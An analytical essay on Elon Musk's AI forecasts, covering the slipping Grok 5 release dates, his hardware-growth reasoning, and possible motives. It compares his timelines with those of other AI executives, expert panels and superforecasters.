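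Musk's serious miss was on Grok 5. On 7 August 2025 he wrote that it would be out before the end of the year and would be "crushingly good". At a conference in November he gave a new date, the first quarter of 2026, which IBTimes UK later compared with the August post. He also said there that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. In June 2026 Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that the first quarter had passed without a release and that Grok 4, then almost a year old, scored below models from more than ten competitors.

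Meanwhile, Musk announced smaller upgrades at short notice. On 8 July 2026, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 would be public the next day. Later that month, Musk promised Grok 4.6 for about 7 August and Grok 4.7 a few weeks later, according to Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026).

By 10 November Musk was working on Grok 4.8. Asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model for everyday work, he replied, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He added that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That puts his deadline between 10 January and 10 February 2027.

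If Grok 5 comes out in that window, it will be more than a year late. Its expected date moved by 1.03 to 1.11 years in the 1.26 years between August 2025 and November 2026, a drift of 0.8 to 0.9. (The two statements don't match exactly, because in November Musk was predicting how good the model would be and only implying that it would be finished.)

Musk's goal for Grok 5 has also become more modest. In November 2025 he said it would lead the world on every measure. A year later he said it would pass Opus 5.5. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, the day before, so Grok 5 could meet the new target and still not be in first place.

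### Would Grok 5 be AGI, and has Grok discovered anything?

In October 2025 Musk estimated the probability that Grok 5 would achieve AGI at "10% and rising". Nobody can check the outcome until the model exists. Even then, we would learn very little about his judgement from a failure, because failure would be 90 per cent likely if his estimate was exactly right and almost certain if the true chance was practically zero.

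The phrase "and rising" is easier to criticise, because Musk gave it as a reason to expect more, and thirteen months later he was promising only that Grok 5 would beat a particular rival. He also predicted that Grok 5 would be better at AI engineering than Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who once led Tesla's self-driving work. That forecast is unresolved for the same reason.

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk forecast that Grok would discover useful new technology by the end of 2026, and perhaps by the end of 2025. He thought it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years, or by July 2027.

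Grok has not yet produced anything widely recognised as new technology or new physics. The technology forecast will probably fail, since its deadline is 31 December. The physics forecast has another seven months, but it would need a much better model than Grok 4.8 seems to be. Other companies' models produced new results in theoretical physics in the autumn of 2026, so Musk's physics forecast would arguably have come true well before its deadline if he had said "AI" instead of "Grok".

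### Does the record carry over to "all fields"?

Gizmodo linked Musk's AI forecasts to his failed predictions in April 2024, when it opened a list of those predictions with his forecast to Tangen that AI would soon be smarter than the smartest human. One reason to compare his AI forecasts with his self-driving deadlines is that they are similar. Musk was "very confident" about robotaxis in 2019, and said of self-driving that year, "That is not a question mark." He often predicted that self-driving would arrive "this year" or "next year", as he does for AI, and the date then slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed.

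Musk also had better information about Tesla than he has about AI in general. He could ask the engineers, look at the test results and decide how much to spend. He can't do any of this at Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is little reason to expect his dates for the whole field to be more accurate than those for his own cars.

Self-driving cars depend on safety approval and hardware, while much of the work in the all-fields forecast needs neither, but approval doesn't explain most of the delay. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the main obstacles to expansion were still technological and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, ABC Color reported. Approval is an obstacle for the Cybercab. According to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), American rules generally require a brake pedal, a manufacturer can get an exemption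 for at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Tesla has not applied for one.

Musk also cannot easily blame hardware, because in 2019 he said the cars already had the hardware they needed. By his account, the missing part was software. Self-driving software is AI, so his record on cars is more relevant to his AI forecasts than his record on rockets, for example.

A better objection is that driving demands unusual reliability. Musk said in 2017 that a system that works 99.9 per cent of the time isn't good enough to let a driver sleep, because nobody would accept a crash on one trip in a thousand. In mathematics, an AI can fail 999 times and still be useful if it succeeds once, because a computer can pick out the correct proof. AI could therefore beat people in some fields long before it is reliable enough to drive. But the all-fields forecast also covers medicine, law and engineering, where a rare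 bad mistake can outweigh a lot of good work.

Musk benefits more from the fact that any company can make his AI forecasts come true. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so if Musk had predicted in 2019 that some company would be running robotaxis the following year, he would have been right.

Musk's more ambitious self-driving promises would have failed even if other companies' cars had counted. Waymo and Tesla together still have far fewer than a million robotaxis, and no company sells a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. A competitor did start a driverless taxi service about five years before Tesla did. But the forecast that AI will "beat all fields" is more like a promise of complete autonomy than a promise of a taxi service in one city, because it is false if people stay ahead in even one field.

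Musk's record on earlier deadlines is therefore relevant to his AI forecast, but it's a poor guide to how late the forecast will be. He expected complete autonomy in two years, and it still hasn't arrived after almost eleven, more than five times as long as he predicted. The Semi took about 2.3 times as long as he predicted, and unsupervised rides in Texas took only 1.05 times as long. Musk's main date for AI to beat all fields is the end of 2027. If the wait, counted from September 2026, exceeded his forecast by the same ratios, AI would beat all fields some time after the start of 2033, in the summer of 2029 or in January 2028, respectively.

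The Texas figure probably overstates Musk's accuracy. He had named seven earlier years for self-driving, and a forecaster who keeps saying "next year" will eventually be right if the event happens at all. He had also narrowed the forecast from complete autonomy to unsupervised driving in two states, and his date was close for only one of them. The five-fold figure may be too harsh, because it comes from one company working on one problem, while the AI forecasts depend on whichever company is fastest.

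## Why Musk's dates are short and why they slip

Musk rarely explains how he arrives at a date. He gave his fullest explanation in the April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, where he reasoned from the growth of computing hardware, which he correctly said was very fast.

### The argument from hardware

Musk's figure of tenfold growth every nine months was the middle of a range. In the passage Marcus quotes, Musk began with tenfold a year, "if not every 6 to nine months". Earlier in 2024, at the Bosch Connected World conference, he put the growth at tenfold every six months, according to New Atlas's *Elon Musk: AI will run out of electricity and transformers in 2025*.

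Musk's critics usually underrate this argument. AI has improved largely because companies have trained models with increasing computing power, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also attributes most of the progress to scale. If hardware does grow 10,000-fold in four years, AI that is well short of human ability today could overtake people before cautious forecasters revise their estimates.

But the result depends heavily on the growth rate, because small differences compound. The first three rows of this table use rates Musk gave in 2024, and the last two use Epoch AI's measurements.

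| What grows | Growth per year | Growth in four years | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware, tenfold a year | 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 4 years |
| AI hardware, tenfold every nine months | 22-fold | 215,000-fold | 3 years |
| AI hardware, tenfold every six months | 100-fold | 100-million-fold | 2 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 10 years |
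| Computing power used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 625-fold | 5.7 years |

Musk told Tangen that new hardware grew tenfold every nine months. Since then it has doubled every nine months.

Musk's figure of tenfold growth a year had some basis. New AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. But Musk exaggerated that growth and extrapolated from an exceptional year. He knew such growth had to end, and joked at the Bosch conference that otherwise the hardware would "exceed the mass of the universe". Growth slowed in the same year as the conference.

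Even Musk's own company has grown more slowly than he described. Colossus had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its successor, Colossus 2, had the power of 1.5 million by November 2026 and was the largest known AI data centre. That is a 15-fold increase in about two years, or a little under fourfold a year.

Musk's mention of software helps his case. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of AI ability is falling. One reader thought 60-fold was too high, but also thought the lower estimate of threefold was too low. Even threefold software progress, combined with fivefold yearly growth in training hardware, would give a 15-fold yearly gain, more than the tenfold Musk started from. Better software may have made up for his overestimate of hardware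 growth.

### From computing power to ability

Even with the right growth rate, Musk's argument lacked the amount of computing power needed to outdo a person.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows why the missing figure matters. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while computing power has multiplied. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, assumes in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that each tenfold increase in training computing power adds the same number of points. If software stays the same, then:

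score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

If computing power grows *g*-fold a year, the wait for a given level of ability is:

years = (target score − present score) ÷ (*b* × log₁₀ *g*)

Musk gave only *g*. Nobody knows the target score, and a high score may not be enough, because the models at the top of the index in November still failed Epoch's own test of employees' work.

The formula does show how far a wrong growth rate would move the forecast. Musk's forecast to Tangen implied a wait of about 1.7 years. If everything else in his reasoning was right, replacing 22-fold growth with the measured fivefold growth in training makes the wait 1.9 times as long and moves the date to July 2027. Using the 2.5-fold growth in new chips moves it to early 2030. (Software progress would make both corrections smaller.) His hardware figure alone could therefore account for a delay of two years or more.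 His present date is 2027, but he has never said that he reached it by redoing the calculation.

In Riyadh in October 2024, Musk told investors that AI would be 10,000 times better in four years, according to Marcus's account in Mind Matters. He was applying a multiple directly to ability rather than to hardware. The number of chips can grow 10,000-fold, but it's hard to say what it would mean for one lawyer to be 10,000 times better than another.

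More hardware helps, but it hasn't been enough to put xAI ahead of its rivals, so the amount of hardware is an unreliable guide to when AI will reach a particular ability. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, yet in autumn 2025 Grok 4 completed only as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026 Musk's company had the largest known data centre, and he still rated Grok 4.8 below Claude Opus 5.5.

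### The shortages Musk predicted

Marcus also complained that Musk, speaking in Riyadh, never considered bottlenecks in data or computing. That is unfair, because Musk had discussed limits on computing earlier in the year. He told Tangen that the industry had been short of chips in 2023 and was becoming short of voltage transformers, which reduce the voltage of grid power for data centres. The Irish Times quoted him as saying that the limit would be electricity in "a year or two". At the Bosch conference, he had predicted more specifically that in 2025 companies would be unable to find enough electricity to run all their chips.

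Chips remained a bottleneck for longer than he expected. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on chip production in 2025. SpaceX admitted in its 2026 share prospectus that its plan for AI data centres in orbit needed far more chips than the company could get, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. Electricity has also been a constraint, but it didn't stop construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

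In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Cheeky Pint, Musk said that people from software were "about to have a hard lesson in hardware", because power plants are difficult to build and utilities move slowly. He was probably right, but someone who expects one shortage after another should give later dates than the growth curve suggests. Musk seems not to have adjusted his dates for the shortages. Early in 2025 he said that AI developers had used up all human knowledge as training data during 2024, according to NDTV. That June he still thought superintelligence might arrive within the year.

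The supply of AI chips may also become a tighter constraint around the time of his current deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of these chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that within a few years they may hold so much of the supply that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so speeding up production much further would be very hard.

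### Honest optimism

Musk may simply believe his dates. Just before Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he had admitted his earlier forecasts for self-driving cars were too optimistic. At the unveiling, he admitted his optimism about time frames, then said production would start "before 2027, let me put it that way", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Hilariously Claims Tesla Cybercab Will Be Available in 2-3 Years*.

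Tesla met that date, which is slight evidence that Musk can correct for his optimism when he thinks about it. In his AI forecasts, the closest he comes to this is sometimes adding a fallback year.

Musk gave some of his short dates when he had little AI to sell. He meant his 2014 warning to be private, and he made his five-year forecast in 2020, three years before he founded xAI. Tesla's self-driving software gave him some stake in AI's reputation at the time, but a much smaller one than he has now.

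Musk's court testimony is also some evidence that he doesn't shorten his dates to impress investors. If he did, he would probably give a later date under oath, when exaggeration carries more risk. But the 2027 date he gave the jury in April 2026 was no later than the "year or two" he forecast in June, shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public. The comparison is imperfect because he testified in public, weeks before the share sale, and the June forecast was for a harder event.

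Honest optimism better explains why Musk first set short dates than why he kept setting them. His predicted date for AI smarter than any one human slipped by nearly a year for each year that passed. An honest forecaster who keeps predicting too early should eventually allow more time.

### Promotion

Marcus thinks Musk's motive is financial. In September 2026 he wrote that Musk's projections miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and asked why Musk would stop while this works and the press lets him.

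Gizmodo argued similarly in December 2025 that Musk's attitude to AGI depends on what will promote his companies at the time. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development while secretly building an AI project at Twitter. Gizmodo concluded that he had never been earnestly worried about AI and was frustrated that OpenAI was ahead. The episode makes him look opportunistic, but the private warning of 2014 counts against the idea that he invented the worry in 2023.

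Musk has had something to gain from short forecasts. When he spoke to Tangen in April 2024, xAI was trying to raise billions of dollars at a valuation of $18 billion, The Irish Times reported. When he told xAI's staff in December 2025 that AGI might come in 2026, he told them that the company could count on $20 billion to $30 billion of funding a year.

Musk's stake was far larger by the time of the all-fields forecast. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public on 12 June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion. Musk held 48.4 per cent of the company, a stake worth more than $900 billion in mid-August, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). A 1 per cent rise in the share price would add about $9 billion to that stake on paper. In August he told employees that AI would make up 99 per cent of SpaceX's value within five years, according to Asianet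 Newsable's *SPCX Stock Slips Overnight*.

Some of his pay depends on the share price as well. Part of his SpaceX stake vests only if the company reaches valuations of several trillion dollars, and one grant also requires enormous computing capacity away from Earth, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Stock Rises Overnight*. He owned about 20 per cent of Tesla at the end of 2025 (The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Owns 20% of Tesla, a Stake Worth Roughly $200 Billion* (2026)). Tesla's shareholders have also approved an award of up to $1 trillion in shares, but he had earned none of it when Tesla reported his 2025 pay because the company had not met any of the targets (Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* (2026)).

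SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that Musk's statements could raise or lower its share price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). The warning doesn't show whether dated AI forecasts raise the price. SpaceX's shares were slipping when Asianet Newsable reported Musk's 99 per cent remark, but one night of trading is far too little to test Marcus's claim. A proper test would compare share prices just before and after dozens of forecasts, and Marcus doesn't offer one.

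The prospectus is a more interesting comparison, because misleading investors in it can have legal consequences. SpaceX wrote that data centres in space rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) called this far more cautious than the vision Musk had presented publicly. But American law requires companies to list their risks, so the contrast is weak evidence of what Musk believes.

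Musk called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and said that Anthropic was in front. This praise for a competitor is weaker evidence than it may seem that he was being candid rather than promoting his own business, because Anthropic is also a customer. Epoch AI lists it as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Musk's company.

### Vague events and uncritical reporting

Marcus's complaint that Musk moves his dates "silently" is easier to confirm than his claim about Musk's motive. When Musk gave the jury a date of 2027, he didn't mention that he had once predicted 2025 in almost the same words.

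Musk has been more open about cars, perhaps because anyone can see whether a Tesla still needs a driver. At the end of 2025, people had no similarly visible way to check his AI forecast, because he had never said which tasks AI had to be better at.

Vagueness can't explain why the dates slip, though. Musk's promise that owners could rent out their cars as robotaxis was clear, and its date slipped at almost the same rate as his date for AI smarter than any one human. A vague forecast mostly makes missing a deadline less damaging, because the forecaster never has to admit the miss.

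Reporters can reduce the consequences of a wrong forecast even further. Marcus calls the usual approach "CEO said a thing", in which a journalist reports the forecast without looking up the previous ones. For example, PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, which covers the Tangen interview, quotes several experts on what intelligence means but doesn't mention Musk's earlier dates. One of them, the AI investor Yigit Ihlamur, said "Elon is right" and then predicted that AI would be smarter than people in more areas "but not all", which is a different forecast from Musk's.

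In June 2026 NDTV asked whether AI leaders were overpromising. It noted that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all preparing to sell shares, which gave Musk a motive to overpromise, but it didn't mention that in 2024 he had expected AGI in 2025.

Marcus overstates how rare scrutiny is. The Irish Times reported in 2024, in an article from the Financial Times, that Musk's new date was earlier than his previous one and that some of his boldest predictions had not come true. Gizmodo put the abandoned 2025 date in its headline. Marcus credits Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist with challenging Musk. He criticises The Information for not evaluating the forecasts, although it had published an article on Musk's unmet promises at the end of 2025. This scrutiny does not seem to have changed how Musk forecasts, so more of it might not either.

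### Other AI executives

If commercial interest alone produced short dates, other executives with AI to sell should give them too. Several do.

Fortune reported in September 2025 that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. In June 2026 NDTV quoted him as saying that this should not take much longer than 2027. The quotation is undated and may be old, so it's only weak evidence that he has kept to his forecast, but there is no sign that he has moved it far. If he still expects this by 2027, his deadline is about the same as Musk's, for a slightly easier event.

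Sam Altman's dates have moved earlier. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to "do things that we ourselves cannot do". At a summit in India in February 2026, he said superintelligence could arrive within two years, by early 2028. The shift is probably smaller than it looks, because his wording changed and 2030 was the latest he expected, while early 2028 was a possibility.

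In an interviewer's recording that circulated on 1 September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was "on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that he now thought it might happen. His account of his earlier view seems inconsistent with what he told the German newspaper Die Welt eleven months before the recording circulated. He said then that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond human reach, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence.

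Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in early 2024 that AGI could be achieved by 2030. That was about five years later than the date Musk gave Tangen, even though Hassabis was also selling AI. We can't tell from this one forecast whether Hassabis has changed his date over time.

The executives' dates are close enough together to fit the promotion account, but they might agree for other reasons. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start or run an AI company, and executives see unreleased models before the public does. Forecasts from people who don't need to sell AI can help separate these explanations.

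### Forecasters with less to sell

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, about AI's future. Some of the experts work in the industry, but few have anything like Musk's stake. The institute surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually carefully. A commercially available system must:

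- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039. Including the chance that it doesn't happen this century lowers that figure to about 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25). Musk's target is harder in most respects, and his last date for it is more than a decade before 2039.

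The panel had not forecast a date for AGI before, so we can't tell whether its forecast has moved. But its members now expect AI to change society more than they did nine months earlier. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

These forecasters have been wrong in the opposite direction from Musk. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3 hours 24 minutes. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier round the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.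 Claude and Levent Alpöge solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis, 13 years before that deadline. The panel's date of 2050 is therefore a poor standard for judging Musk's, and the right date could easily fall between the two.

AI researchers have also moved their dates earlier. In 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated their survey with 2,778 researchers, who on average gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date. They gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Researchers therefore already considered Musk's main date an outside possibility three years before he replied to Chollet.

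The AI Futures Project is the hardest comparison to reconcile with the view that short dates are promotion. Its members are best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They have no AI models to sell, though they have a reputation for short timelines to protect. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

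Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, puts that milestone between mid-2027 and early 2028. Another co-author gives it a 60 per cent chance by January 2030. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project uses "AGI" for a later milestone, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is close to Musk's "all fields" without the physical work. So Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of fast progress, expects AI to replace programmers in the period when Musk expects it to beat every field.

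| Forecaster | Event | Date | How the date has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI beats all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 | His dates for AI smarter than any one human have moved later since 2024 |
| Amodei | AI better than humans at almost everything | 2027 or a little later | Apparently little |
| Altman | Superintelligence | By early 2028, perhaps | Earlier since September 2025 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2030, perhaps | Unknown |
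| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Earlier by 13 years since 2022 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Unknown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Unknown |

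Kokotajlo and his colleagues, unlike Musk, publish comparisons of their predictions with events. Their latest comparison found that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed that *AI 2027* predicted. They also list what they got wrong, including China's response, and explain each change to their model. Someone can therefore give short dates and still leave a record that others can learn from. Musk could do the same in a few sentences, and he would lose little by it unless the dates are useful to him as publicity. I think his failure to explain his missed dates is better evidence that he uses them for promotion than the dates themselves are.

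When Musk dropped his 2025 date that year, other forecasters' dates were commonly slipping too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who regularly update their dates for AGI, which FutureSearch defines for this purpose as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Only one of these forecasters, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier in 2025.

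Between January and April 2026, everyone else in the comparison who changed their date moved it earlier. Musk moved his later between Davos and his testimony, but he had little room to do otherwise. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 can respond to a few months of good progress by saying 2030. Musk's nearer date at Davos was only eleven months away, so even very fast progress would at best have allowed him to keep it.
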